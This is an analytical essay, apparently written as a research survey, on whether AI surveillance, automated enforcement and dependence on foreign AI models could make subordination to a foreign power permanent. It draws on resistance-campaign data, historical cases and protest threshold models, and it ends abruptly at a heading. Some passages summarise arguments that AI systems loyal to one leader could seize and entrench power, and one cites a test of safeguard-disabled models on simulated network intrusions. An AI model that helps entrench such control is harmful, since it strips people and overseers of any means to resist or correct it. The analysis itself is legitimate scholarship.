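# Whether AI-enabled enforcement would make subordination to a foreign power permanent

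## The four ways out of foreign control and the claim that AI would end them

Subordination, in international politics, is a lasting condition in which a foreign power, the hegemon, can override the major decisions of a people or a state. It may take the form of occupation, annexation, a protectorate or a client government. Peoples who have escaped subordination have mostly done so through some mix of four routes: mass protest, disobedience among the hegemon's soldiers and police, help from a rival power, and control becoming too expensive for the hegemon to maintain. Artificial intelligence bears on all four. Cameras and software can pick out organisers, machines can do work that police and soldiers might refuse to do, and a government that relies on foreign AI models can lose access to them within days. The argument is that these tools together would close every route and make subordination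 permanent.

### Degrees and forms of subordination

Subordination comes in degrees. Lake (2009), in *Regional hierarchy*, measures it by how many of the weaker state's actions the dominant state can regulate. Spheres of influence, in which the dominant state forbids weaker ones to ally or trade with other great powers, are in the middle of his scale, and empires are at the far end. Lake's definition also includes consent, in that the dominant state supplies order and the subordinate accepts its commands as legitimate. This view has some support, since states in such relationships spend significantly less of their GDP on defence than other states do, which Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, interprets as a trade of sovereignty for protection. A state that likes this trade does not need a way out. The definition above is wider than Lake's because it also covers rule by force.

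Occupation is the clearest case of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in *Contemporary challenges to IHL* (international humanitarian law), defines it as a state's effective control, without consent, over territory to which it has no sovereign title. The Palestinian territories are an example. The International Court of Justice used the term "Occupied Palestinian Territory" in the title of its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's wall, an opinion cited in *Determining the beginning and end of an occupation under international humanitarian law*.

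In a protectorate, the weaker state continues to exist, but a foreign power takes over part of its government. According to the International Court of Justice (1952), Morocco remained a sovereign state under the 1912 Treaty of Fez, but France exercised certain sovereign powers in Morocco's name and, in principle, conducted all its international relations. The treaty stayed in force until 1956.

East Germany was a client state of the Soviet Union, formally its equal but in practice its subordinate. *Hierarchy under anarchy* (Wendt and Friedheim 1995) calls this relationship an informal empire. In client rule, an allied group inside the client state adopts the policies that the dominant state prefers and gets that state's support in return. *Indirect Rule* (Lake 2024) traces this exchange through the history of US foreign relations. Such informal arrangements matter most today because strong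 norms and sanctions now impede annexation and colonial rule, as *Political Survival and Sovereignty in International Relations* (Savage) points out.

### What each exit route requires

Mass mobilization means large-scale protest, strikes or refusal to cooperate by the subordinate population. People must be able to find out who else is willing, agree on a time and place, and turn out in numbers too large to arrest. Finding out who else is willing is often the hard part. Where stating a political view is dangerous, people hide their real views in public (preference falsification), so a population that mostly wants the foreigners gone can seem resigned even to its own members. Strikes also require a ruler who needs the strikers' work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) notes that states living on oil revenue rather than taxes can be less responsive to their citizens.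 A hegemon that wants only a naval base or a buffer zone from a territory is probably in a similar position, with or without AI.

Security-force defection occurs when soldiers, police or officials refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. It requires that humans, who can refuse, carry out the arrests and shootings. Kulveit and colleagues describe two resulting checks on governments. First, a government cannot do too much harm to the people from whom it recruits its forces, since those forces can overthrow it or let others do so. Second, units and individuals can refuse particular orders. Foreign rule weakens the first check when the hegemon sends its own troops, who have no relatives in the crowd. But most hegemons also use local intermediaries, people in the subordinate society who govern, police or collect information for them. Savage cites Ramzan Kadyrov, who helps Russia govern Chechnya,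 and the Georgian leader Eduard Shevardnadze, who accepted Russian bases in the early 1990s in exchange for help against an uprising. Savage argues that intermediaries make such bargains to survive politically. The same motive can turn them against the hegemon once it seems to be losing.

Rival sponsorship is money, arms, recognition, markets or technology that a competitor of the hegemon gives to the subordinate side. It requires a rival that has both the ability to reach the subordinate and a reason to do so. Savage recounts that Russia and the United States have competed for influence in Central Asia, sometimes trying to outdo each other. Such competition gives a small state bargaining power. The ban on outside alliances that defines a sphere of influence is the hegemon's attempt to prevent rival sponsorship in advance. Sponsorship can also move the subordinate from one hegemon to another.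 Abkhazia and South Ossetia broke from Georgia's control with Russian support, and on Savage's account such breakaway regions gain autonomy from their old state while passing part of their sovereignty to the new patron.

The cost of control is what the hegemon bears to keep a subordinate in place, including monitoring, force, payments to local rulers and the penalties that other states impose. It offers a way out only if the hegemon feels it. Lake's earlier article *Anarchy, hierarchy, and the variety of international relations* (1996) describes a trade-off in which tighter control lowers the expected losses from a partner's opportunism but raises the costs of governing. A hegemon that weighs the two will therefore tighten its hold until one more step would cost more than the disloyalty it prevents. If AI makes each step less costly, the hegemon will stop at a tighter level of control. A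 hegemon may also avoid much of the cost at first. According to Wikisum's summary of the article, the Soviet Union extracted considerable resources from eastern Europe until 1956, which kept its net costs down.

When rising costs end foreign control, they often do so through a change at the centre, meaning a new government, policy or regime in the hegemon. Such a change can also happen for reasons that have little to do with the subordinates, such as a lost war elsewhere or a revolution at home. It therefore lies partly outside the four routes, so closing them would not necessarily make subordination permanent.

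### How AI is supposed to close them

AI surveillance uses software to identify people and sort through what cameras, phones and networks record about them. According to the argument that it would prevent mass mobilization, the software links names to faces and messages, works out who associates with whom, and flags a group while it is still small, so the police can detain its organisers before a crowd forms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with sufficiently advanced systems might predict and shut down unrest before it could exert meaningful pressure. People who expect the authorities to be watching also say less, so each possible protester sees fewer allies. The same tools could watch police officers for signs of disloyalty and track the couriers and bank transfers through which a rival sends help.

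In automated enforcement, machines detect offences, punish people or use force with little or no human decision in each case. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026) compares it to speed cameras that cover every rule: the system notices the offence, links it to the offender's government record and issues the fine at once. If a curfew or a ban on assembly were enforced this way, constables could no longer choose to overlook offences. Armed machines would likewise remove soldiers' discretion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that even dictators depend on many people's cooperation, but that AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace those people and make strikes ineffective too. That argument concerns robots that can fully replace soldiers and AI that surpasses top human experts, capabilities that Forethought places far beyond the systems of 2025.

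Dependence on foreign models works differently. An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Its developer usually keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet, so the customer would have nothing that still worked if the developer or its government ended the service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone with enough computing hardware can download and run without the developer's permission.

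Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a paper that they released before peer review, apply to frontier models two ideas from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect) or monitor what passes through it (the panopticon effect). From there the route to political control is short:

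1. A government comes to rely on foreign models for cyber defence, administration or its digital economy.
2. The hegemon withdraws access, or lets it be known that it could.
3. It restores access selectively, on conditions such as limits on technology cooperation with a rival.

The last step would close off rival sponsorship, since the subordinate must refuse the rival's help to keep the hegemon's. It would also make control cheaper, because an administrative order costs far less than a garrison. Such orders can already restrict access to AI. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to disable its two most advanced models for all users worldwide, including those in allied countries. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China hold about ninety per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, which leaves most governments with few suppliers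 to choose from. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between states, likewise predicts that countries without their own AI will face foreign supply-chain risks.

Woodward and Rogoyski also raise the main objection, which is that coercion encourages countries to find alternatives. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS signals in a crisis, and Europe, Russia and China each paid for a satellite system of their own. Open-weight AI models are a cheaper alternative. They are less capable than the leading American models, though the gap is narrowing. In a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 on average reached step 17 of a simulated 32-step network intrusion, while the leading American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached step 28.5. A downloaded copy cannot be recalled, but running it takes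 chips and electricity, and China could restrict the next version.

The full claim, then, rests on four premises:

1. The hegemon can detect and break up organisation before it grows, and can keep doing so as people adapt.
2. Machines do so much of the enforcing that human refusal no longer matters.
3. Neither a rival nor freely available technology can replace what the hegemon supplies.
4. The apparatus stays cheap enough that the hegemon never prefers to let go.

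Subordination would be permanent only if AI closed all four routes. A people with one route still open may escape, though it would presumably wait longer than a people with four.

### Control of populations and control of governments

The premises treat two targets of enforcement as one. The hegemon, or a client government using its tools, can watch and police the population. The hegemon can also discipline the subordinate government by threatening to take away technology it depends on. Success against one target does not carry over to the other. Face recognition in a capital's streets does little to stop a cabinet from signing a treaty with a rival, and losing its AI models does not stop a ministry from calling a general strike. Surveillance and automated enforcement mainly affect mass mobilization and security-force defection, while dependence on foreign models mainly affects rival sponsorship,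 and both affect cost.

If a client government polices its people with systems that run on the hegemon's models, the hegemon can discipline it by threatening its hold on power, which on Savage's account is what intermediaries care about most. But a client that can police its people with open-weight models on its own hardware has less need of the hegemon's soldiers, and so less reason to obey. Its people might be no freer, even though the state had become more independent.

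### Two meanings of "permanent"

In the strong sense, permanent subordination is impossible to leave. This is lock-in, a political arrangement so stable that nothing foreseeable inside or outside it would end it. In the weak sense, leaving is possible but takes much longer. Suppose a subordinate people had a constant 2 per cent chance of getting free each year. Its chance of having done so would pass one half after about 34 years. If the yearly chance were 0.2 per cent, that would take about 346 years. Subordination would then probably outlast everyone alive at the start, but it would not be lock-in, because leaving would still be possible.

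Some authors make the strong claim or something close to it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a view on which the first state to build sufficiently powerful AI could forcibly stop all other AI programmes and so make its dominance permanent. Forethought argues that leaders who seized power with AI could keep it indefinitely by having AI systems pursue their goals far into the future, and that if they ruled the leading AI country, they might also come to control the rest of the world. Both arguments depend on the hegemon itself staying the same. Closing all four exit routes would not ensure that, and a change at the centre could still release the subordinates. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also notes doubts about whether the winner of an AI race could remain internally stable. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum,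 considers lock-in by a totalitarian regime not particularly likely, given the technical obstacles and the resistance such a regime would meet at home and abroad, but does not rule it out. The weak claim could be true even if AI only made each route harder.

### What the evidence can show

Testing either claim would take decades of observing a hegemon with mature AI enforcement, which no one has done, so the evidence is indirect. History can show which routes out of foreign control peoples have used and under what conditions, but nearly all of the cases predate the technology. Theoretical models can show what would follow if monitoring became cheaper or soldiers became replaceable, but not whether either has happened. Systems now used in Xinjiang, the Palestinian territories and occupied Ukraine show what surveillance does to a population today and how many people it still takes to run, but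 not how those conflicts will end. Technology cut-offs are the best evidence on control of governments, though losing a supplier for a few weeks is far less severe than subordination. Trials of AI systems and autonomous weapons measure what a machine can do under test conditions, which may not match what an occupying army could rely on.

Statistical studies come closest to measuring an effect of surveillance on protest, but most of them concern people under their own government. The arguments also focus on domestic rule. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson 2025) is concerned with authoritarianism at home, and Kulveit and colleagues write about states and their citizens. Results from domestic rule may overstate or understate what surveillance would achieve for a foreign ruler. A foreign power may find fewer willing informers and face a population that national feeling already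 unites, so the same cameras could achieve less. But its troops may be readier to shoot, and it may need nothing from the population except quiet. It can also withdraw and survive, as France did from Morocco, whereas a dictator who gives up control of his own country usually loses everything. The cost-of-control route depends on that difference, and a study of domestic repression cannot measure how much it matters.

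## What history shows about how subordinate peoples and states became independent

### How the campaign data measure success

Most of the statistics on how people remove unwanted rulers come from a dataset called Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO). *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth 2008) introduced its first version, which covers 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The paper defines a campaign as a series of observable, continuous tactics in pursuit of a political objective. Unlike a riot, a campaign has recognisable leaders and often a name, and it can last for days or years. Nearly all the campaigns in the data aimed to bring down a government, expel a foreign power or secede, so the overall figures combine campaigns against foreign rulers with campaigns against domestic ones.

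Each campaign has one entry, for its peak year, and is labelled violent or nonviolent according to its main method. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending (one year from the peak in later versions) and had a discernible effect on the result. Large concessions short of the goal count as limited success. Campaigns still running when the data end, such as the West Papuan campaign against Indonesia, count as failures. By this standard, 53 per cent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of violent ones. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended by then, 51 per cent of the nonviolent ones and 26 per cent of the violent ones succeeded outright.

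The dataset omits campaigns that police break up in their infancy, which is when AI surveillance is supposed to work. Stephan and Chenoweth call this omission the study's major limitation. A later version, NAVCO 2.1, includes only campaigns that drew at least 1,000 participants in some year. If a hegemon became very good at detaining organisers early, there would be fewer campaigns to record, but the success rate of those recorded might not change.

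The main finding is also disputed. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) re-analyses *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), the book that grew out of the article. The re-analysis reports that the book misstated some results and that the advantage of nonviolence does not hold after modest changes to the statistical models. The book now has an erratum and corrected tables from April 2026, and Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a joint reply from August whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mostly about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones. How often peoples under foreign rule escape it by any method is a count, so it depends less on the choice of model, though it still depends on how researchers classify the cases.

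### Foreign occupation and secession

*The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's book, reports that nonviolence greatly improved the odds of success against domestic regimes but only slightly improved them against foreign occupation. No nonviolent secession campaign succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did.

In their draft paper *Does Violent Secessionism Work?*, Griffiths and Wasser re-examined NAVCO's categories and found that they do not cleanly separate secession from other campaigns. Of the 75 campaigns against occupation, 33, such as the French and Polish resistance to Nazi Germany, opposed a military force with no legal title to the territory. The other 42, including those in Angola, Tibet and East Timor, were independence movements against a power with some legal claim. The four campaigns classified as successful secessions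 were Bangladesh, Croatia, Aceh and Tigray, though Aceh and Tigray won autonomy without statehood. NAVCO classifies the Estonian and Latvian movements, which won statehood peacefully, as campaigns against a regime. The finding that peaceful secession never works therefore depends partly on how NAVCO classifies campaigns.

Griffiths and Wasser then assembled a wider set of 315 independence movements between 1900 and 2006 and counted how many won full independence within a year of their peak. They also lowered the threshold for calling a movement violent from 1,000 battle deaths to 25.

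| Type of movement | Violent: success rate (number) | Nonviolent: success rate (number) |
|---|---|---|
| Overseas colonies with a legal right to independence after 1960 | 100% (5) | 100% (53) |
| Other overseas territories | 46% (13) | 39% (41) |
| Territories adjoining the ruling state | 14% (111) | 22% (92) |

Where a territory lay and whether international law recognised its claim (the table's rows) predicted the outcome much better than whether its people took up arms (the columns). In 1960 the United Nations declared that overseas colonies were entitled to independence, and every movement in the set that qualified under this rule became independent. Peoples whose land adjoins the ruler's own succeeded less than a fifth of the time. The history of decolonisation is therefore unreliable as a general forecast. Most colonies became independent when holding them had become illegitimate,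 and a future hegemon that rules a neighbouring people may face no such pressure.

NAVCO's definition of success also excludes peoples freed mainly because their ruler lost a war or collapsed. The Nazis withdrew from Greece, but *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns* does not count the Greek resistance as a full success, because the resistance was not solely responsible for the withdrawal. This rule makes sense for judging resistance movements, but it omits cases needed to estimate how long subordination lasts.

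### Defection and outside support in the numbers

In their 2008 article, Stephan and Chenoweth estimated how security-force defections related to campaign outcomes, holding other recorded factors constant. They counted only large-scale failures to carry out orders, not individual desertions. Among nonviolent campaigns, the ratio of successes to failures was about 46 times as high where defections occurred. The article describes this as making success 46 times more likely, but the figure compares odds, not probabilities. If, without defections, one campaign succeeded for every four that failed, the estimate would imply between eleven and twelve successes for every failure with defections. Among violent campaigns, the association was much weaker and not statistically significant.

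I would not put much weight on the exact size, and neither should anyone using it to forecast what robots would do.

The estimate rests on 94 campaigns, and the data include any defection up to the campaign's end without recording the order of events. Soldiers often change sides because a government is already falling, so some of the association probably reflects success leading to defection. The raw shares are more informative. Large-scale defections occurred in about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 per cent of successful violent ones, so nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without them. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civil servants or other civilians may shift loyalty where soldiers do not, as in many of the 1989 revolutions. Replacing soldiers with machines would not by itself have prevented those shifts, although some governments may have given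 way because they doubted that their troops would fire.

Foreign rule probably weakens this route. Stephan and Chenoweth note that resisters may have less leverage over opponents who differ from them in language, religion or culture. *Resistance Is Not Futile* (2026) finds that campaigns made up solely of politically excluded ethnic groups succeed less often than campaigns made up of privileged ones, though the excluded groups still did better with peaceful tactics than with violent ones.

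By contrast, overt military or economic aid from a foreign state nearly tripled the ratio of success to failure for violent campaigns, and international sanctions on the ruler more than doubled it, though both results are only weakly significant. Neither had a detectable effect for nonviolent campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that armed groups can fight with foreign weapons and few members, whereas a peaceful movement depends on local participation. Foreign money may tempt its activists to neglect recruiting and make them look like agents of another state. The measure excludes covert aid, diplomatic pressure and help from private organisations, so it is weak evidence about the effect of recognition, which was the main thing the Baltic movements needed from abroad.

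Foreign sponsorship of rebel groups has already declined once for reasons other than technology. Chenoweth notes that the United States and the Soviet Union armed and financed dozens of rebel groups during the Cold War, and that state support for such groups fell sharply after the Soviet Union broke up. Access to this route to independence depends heavily on whether great powers are competing.

### The decline in success

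By Chenoweth's count, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones have succeeded since 2010. The nonviolent rate was 65 per cent in the 1990s. The Nonviolent Action Lab, a research group at Harvard, reports a much higher failure rate for mass movements demanding democracy, with about 90 per cent defeated since 2010.

The two figures can both be true because they appear to measure different things. Chenoweth counts campaigns to remove a government or win territory, and a campaign succeeds if the ruler falls, whatever comes next. The Lab refers to movements that demanded democracy, and gives no dataset or definition of defeat. In Egypt, for example, protesters forced out President Hosni Mubarak in 2011, which meets Chenoweth's definition of success. But military rule returned one year after an elected president took office, which looks like a defeat for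 democracy. The Lab's figure may also include years after 2019, when Chenoweth's data end. The one-third figure is the better guide for questions about independence because its definition is public and includes territorial goals, but most of the campaigns behind it faced domestic rulers.

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns began falling too early for modern AI to have caused the decline. *Updating nonviolent campaigns* (Chenoweth and Shay, 2022) dates the fall to 2001, but police did not widely use face recognition based on deep learning until the later 2010s. Average peak participation in these campaigns also fell, from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010.

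The reasons for this are less clear, and Chenoweth has emphasised different ones. In *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*, an interview with Nicholasen, Chenoweth blamed "smart repression", in which governments use social media to find and single out organisers. In Sudan in 2011, for example, the security services allegedly set up a fake Facebook page for an uprising. Some 17,000 people signed up, and officers arrested some of those who came and tortured some of them for their passwords. Waging Nonviolence, summarising a 2017 article by Chenoweth, adds that governments had become better at keeping elites loyal and preventing defections in the security forces.

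By 2020 Chenoweth found changes in the movements themselves more convincing. They had become smaller, relied too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes, organised online without building lasting organisations, and more often tolerated violent fringes. More than half of nonviolent movements had such a fringe in the 2010s, up from about a third in earlier decades. In a graduate student paper, *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, Holmberg (2023) ran the same statistical tests on campaigns from 1945 to 1999 and from 2000 to 2013. The later campaigns were worse at mobilising people and at exploiting what their opponents depended on. Holmberg lacked the data to test the effect of online organising.

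These explanations overlap more than the debate between them suggests. A movement that organises on social media is easier to watch, and one whose organisers are in prison will be smaller. But repression up to 2019 does not seem to have stopped people from turning out. Organisers launched 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, up from 60 in the previous decade, which was itself a record. Large protests got results less often, however. If AI surveillance works as its proponents claim, the number of campaigns should fall as well. Statistical studies of surveillance and protest test that prediction more directly.

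### Intermediaries and the price of empire

The historian Ronald Robinson studied the people who helped empires rather than those who resisted them. In *Non-European Foundations of European Imperialism* (1972), he argued that European powers could rule large territories cheaply only because local people did most of the work of governing. Chiefs, landlords, merchants and clerks collected taxes and kept order in exchange for protection, trade or office. British India is the usual example: about a thousand senior civil servants ran an administration for more than 300 million people, and nearly everyone below them was Indian.

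In Robinson's account of decolonisation, nationalists won when they persuaded enough intermediaries to stop cooperating. Colonial rulers who had run out of collaborators had to leave or fight, and they would not accept the losses and expense of fighting. On this view, mass mobilisation helps cause defections, and defections make ruling more expensive. A strike matters partly because it shows a village headman or a police sergeant that he may be on the losing side, and if he stops cooperating, the ruler must replace him with someone more expensive from home.

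The collaboration theory explains colonial withdrawals better than it predicts them, because almost any withdrawal can be attributed afterward to a failure of collaboration. It still helps identify what AI would have to replace. Cameras could do some of an informer's work, and software could do some of a clerk's. But chiefs also lent the empire their standing with their own people. It is hard to see how a machine could supply that, though the foreign power might no longer need it.

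Soviet control of Eastern Europe shows how relying on local intermediaries can burden the dominant power. The political scientist Valerie Bunce argued in *The Empire Strikes Back* (1985) that the bloc turned from a Soviet asset into a liability. The client governments had little support at home, so they kept the public quiet with consumer goods and stable prices. When they could not afford this, Moscow had to help, because the collapse of the Polish or Czechoslovak government would have threatened Soviet security and perhaps Soviet rule at home. Their weakness therefore gave them bargaining power, even though Moscow could dictate their foreign policy.

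Economists disagreed about how much trade with Eastern Europe cost the Soviet Union. In *Soviet Subsidization of Trade with Eastern Europe* (1983), Michael Marrese and Jan Vaňous compared prices inside the bloc with what the same goods would have sold for on world markets. The Soviet Union sold oil and raw materials cheaply and paid well for machinery that Western buyers would have taken only at a steep discount. They estimated the subsidy at tens of billions of dollars over the 1960s and 1970s, most of it after oil prices jumped in 1973, and interpreted it as payment for political and military loyalty. Critics replied that the total depended heavily on how steeply they discounted East European machinery. Josef Brada also argued that any closed trading bloc shifts prices in favour of members that lack raw materials, so the Soviet losses need not have been a deliberate purchase of loyalty.

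Moscow let Eastern Europe go in 1989 less because of how much the region cost than because of how a new leadership judged that cost. The oil subsidy was probably well below its peak by then. Bloc oil prices followed a five-year average of world prices, so when world prices collapsed in 1986, the Soviet discount shrank and may even have reversed. But Soviet export earnings had collapsed too, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending.

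### Bangladesh, 1971

At independence, Pakistan consisted of two wings separated by some 1,600 kilometres of India. The eastern wing held most of the people, but the army and much of the state's leadership came from the west. East Pakistan is an imperfect example of foreign rule because it was a province, not a colony. But in 1971 a government based in the other wing overrode its people's decisions.

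Mobilization in East Pakistan was almost total before the fighting began. In the election of December 1970, the Awami League, which wanted autonomy for the east, won 160 of the 162 general seats there, enough for a national majority. When the military ruler, Yahya Khan, postponed the new parliament, the League called for non-cooperation. For most of March 1971, offices, banks and courts in the east followed the League's instructions, and the chief justice in Dhaka refused to swear in a new governor. But the League did not control the army. On the night of 25 March, troops from the west attacked the university, the police and Bengali barracks, and began killing civilians on a large scale.

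Bengali soldiers in the East Bengal Regiment and the East Pakistan Rifles then mutinied, and the mutineers, including officers, gave the resistance its first trained fighters. The mutiny turned the massacre into a war, but the defections followed ethnic lines and did not win it. The West Pakistani soldiers who did most of the repression stayed loyal, and by about May they had retaken the main towns.

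India's support decided the outcome of Bangladesh's war of independence in 1971. India sheltered a government in exile, trained and armed guerrillas, and took in refugees, nearly ten million by its own count. The refugees gave India a pressing reason of its own to end the conflict. China and the United States backed Pakistan, but a treaty with the Soviet Union in August gave India some protection against China. Full-scale war began on 3 December, and the Pakistani forces in the east surrendered on 16 December.

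Distance made East Pakistan harder to hold throughout the conflict. India had banned Pakistani overflights before the crackdown, so reinforcements had to fly or sail around the southern tip of India. But this difficulty alone did not persuade Pakistan's rulers to withdraw, and they held on until they lost the war. If the Indian army had not intervened in 1971, the most likely result would have been a long insurgency with an uncertain outcome.

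### The Baltic states, 1987–91

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940. Open protest became possible only when Gorbachev relaxed censorship and policing, and small demonstrations in 1987 tested how much dissent he would tolerate. By 1988 each republic had a mass movement. On 23 August 1989 up to two million people, out of a combined population of about eight million, formed a human chain from Tallinn to Vilnius.

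The local intermediaries began to change sides. Estonia's legislature, a Soviet institution, declared in November 1988 that its laws took precedence over Moscow's, and the Lithuanian Communist Party broke with the Soviet party a year later. This was the withdrawal of collaboration that Robinson had described, and it let the movements win elections and take over the republics' governments from within.

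Moscow tried both economic pressure and military force. After Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, the Soviet government cut off oil and most gas deliveries. Within about three months, the embargo led the Lithuanian government to agree to suspend the declaration during talks, and Moscow lifted it. The embargo did not make Lithuanians want to stay in the Soviet Union. In January 1991, Soviet forces seized the television tower in Vilnius and killed fourteen people. Large crowds surrounded the parliament, and the troops did not storm it. Boris Yeltsin, then the leader of the Russian republic, flew to Tallinn, signed statements of mutual support with the Baltic governments and urged Russian soldiers not to fire on civilians.

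The forces in the Baltics were more restrained and divided than openly disloyal. Some units had shown they would shoot, but no one in Moscow would take responsibility for ordering them to do so on the scale needed. Soviet units refused more clearly in Moscow that August, when hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev and units declined to attack Yeltsin's headquarters. Estonia and Latvia declared full independence during the coup. Russia and many Western states recognized their independence within days, and the Soviet Union did so on 6 September.

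Rival powers had supplied little beyond this recognition. The United States had never accepted the 1940 annexation, which gave the Baltic claim to independence a legal standing that most Soviet republics lacked, but Western governments were wary of weakening Gorbachev. Independence in September 1991 is hard to imagine without the coup, though the protests had ensured that governments were in place to take advantage of it.

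### Change at the centre

In Portugal, the change of government came from the army. By 1974 the country had been fighting independence movements in Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique for a decade or more, and the guerrillas had Soviet, Chinese or other foreign backing. On 25 April a group of mostly middle-ranking officers overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon. Their first complaints had included promotion rules that favoured conscript officers, but they had also concluded that the wars had no military solution. By the end of 1975 all five of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

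All four routes led up to this. The guerrillas and their sponsors made the wars expensive, and the coup was a defection in the security forces, carried out in the capital by soldiers who had little sympathy for the colonies as such. The coup also affected places where the pressure was weak, since a people can become independent when someone else's resistance has exhausted its ruler. São Tomé and Príncipe had no guerrilla war, but it became independent in July 1975, a few weeks after Mozambique.

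East Timor, which Indonesia invaded in 1975 as Portugal was leaving, waited longer for a similar opportunity. By 1980 the Indonesian army had destroyed most of the armed resistance, and close to a third of the population had died. From 1988 an underground network organised nonviolent protests, often during visits by foreign dignitaries. In 1991 Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people at a funeral procession in Dili. A British cameraman filmed the killings, and the occupation became a diplomatic embarrassment and a growing expense. The decisive change came only in 1998, when an economic crisis and mass protests in Indonesia brought down President Suharto. His successor, B. J. Habibie, allowed a referendum the next year, and almost 80 per cent voted for independence.

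The same change did not free West Papua, whose campaign NAVCO still lists as a failure in 2006. One difference was that the UN Security Council had affirmed East Timor's right to self-determination from the start. A new central government can reconsider whether to keep each subordinate, but it seems to release those where keeping control already causes it problems abroad or at home.

Change at the centre is therefore a fifth route to independence. To close it, the hegemon would have to ensure that its own government could not be overthrown and that its leaders would not change their minds.

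### Whether the routes work separately

The campaign data record each factor only as present or absent in a campaign's peak year, so they cannot show whether defections followed mobilization or foreign aid followed both. They do suggest that adding methods does not always help. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, examined 106 nonviolent campaigns and found no benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle, and some evidence of indirect harm.

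No single route to independence was decisive in every case, though the cases are few and all ended in independence. No state supplied East Timor's resistance, the Baltic states had no army and São Tomé had no war. Individual routes also stalled repeatedly. The Bengalis mobilised almost everyone but were massacred, and their mutineers lost the towns. Moscow took eighteen months to accept Lithuania's declaration of independence. In each instance, pressure led to independence only with the help of something else, such as an invasion or a crisis in the ruling capital.

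The routes to independence also reinforce one another. Crowds gave Baltic officials a reason to change sides, and repression in East Pakistan drove refugees into India, which prompted it to intervene. An enforcement system that broke up crowds early could therefore indirectly weaken defection and foreign sponsorship too. Theorists have modelled this interaction formally. But the links between routes also help resisters get around a blocked one. After Indonesia crushed the guerrillas in East Timor, the independence movement turned to students, priests and foreign media, and then waited eighteen years for Suharto to fall.

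## What theoretical models say about revolt, obedience and the cost of control

The historical cases suggest that the routes to independence reinforce one another, but there are too few cases to show how much harder one route becomes when another is closed. Formal models can show this if their simplifications hold. Most of the theorists had domestic dictators in mind, so their models need some adjustment to fit a foreign ruler.

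### When a protest spreads and when it stalls

Joining a riot gets safer as the riot grows, because each rioter's chance of arrest falls. Granovetter (1978) built a model on this observation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. Each person has a threshold, the number of people who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot even if no one else has, and someone very cautious may wait for 90 others.

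Take 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. That satisfies the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring out the person with threshold 2, and the protest grows until all 100 have joined. Now suppose the police detain the person with threshold 1 the night before. The first protester still comes out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the protest ends with one participant. The other 98 are exactly as discontented as they were before. (Granovetter's own version replaces the missing person with a second one at threshold 2, and the protest stalls in the same way.)

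Then a shock, such as a massacre, a food shortage or news that the hegemon is losing a war, lowers every remaining threshold by two. The people whose thresholds were 1 and 2 now need nobody to go first, so they start. They bring out the people whose thresholds were 3 and 4, and eventually all 99 join. In this crowd a drop of one would have been enough. If the police had detained the ten most willing people, the shock would have had to lower thresholds by ten. Surveillance that finds such people increases the shock a movement needs, but a large enough shock can still start one.

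AI-enabled enforcement could prevent mass revolt if fear of identification made most people unwilling to join under any circumstances. Granovetter's model allows for such people, and no shock of ordinary size would bring them out. But arrests can also increase opposition. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz, 2021) cites research on Saudi Arabia in which imprisoned online activists criticised the government less after their release, while their followers became more hostile to it and more mobilised.

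The police also have to detain the right people. If they had taken the person with threshold 70 from the original crowd, 70 people would still have protested. Granovetter also tried thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 12.2, about six people out of 100 rioted, but with a very slightly wider spread nearly everyone did. A hegemon that measured only average discontent could not have distinguished these two populations.

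Real people are less predictable than fixed thresholds imply. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let members of the crowd occasionally join too early or stay home too long. They found that a little randomness could set off a protest in a group that otherwise had too few people willing to start, and that such effects grew with group size. If someone with a threshold of 60 joined the stalled protest above by mistake and stayed, it would grow from one person to 60 before stalling again. Early arrests are therefore probably less reliable in a city of millions than in a square of 100 people, because some people in a city that size will always misjudge the danger.

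### Hidden opinion and the surprise of 1989

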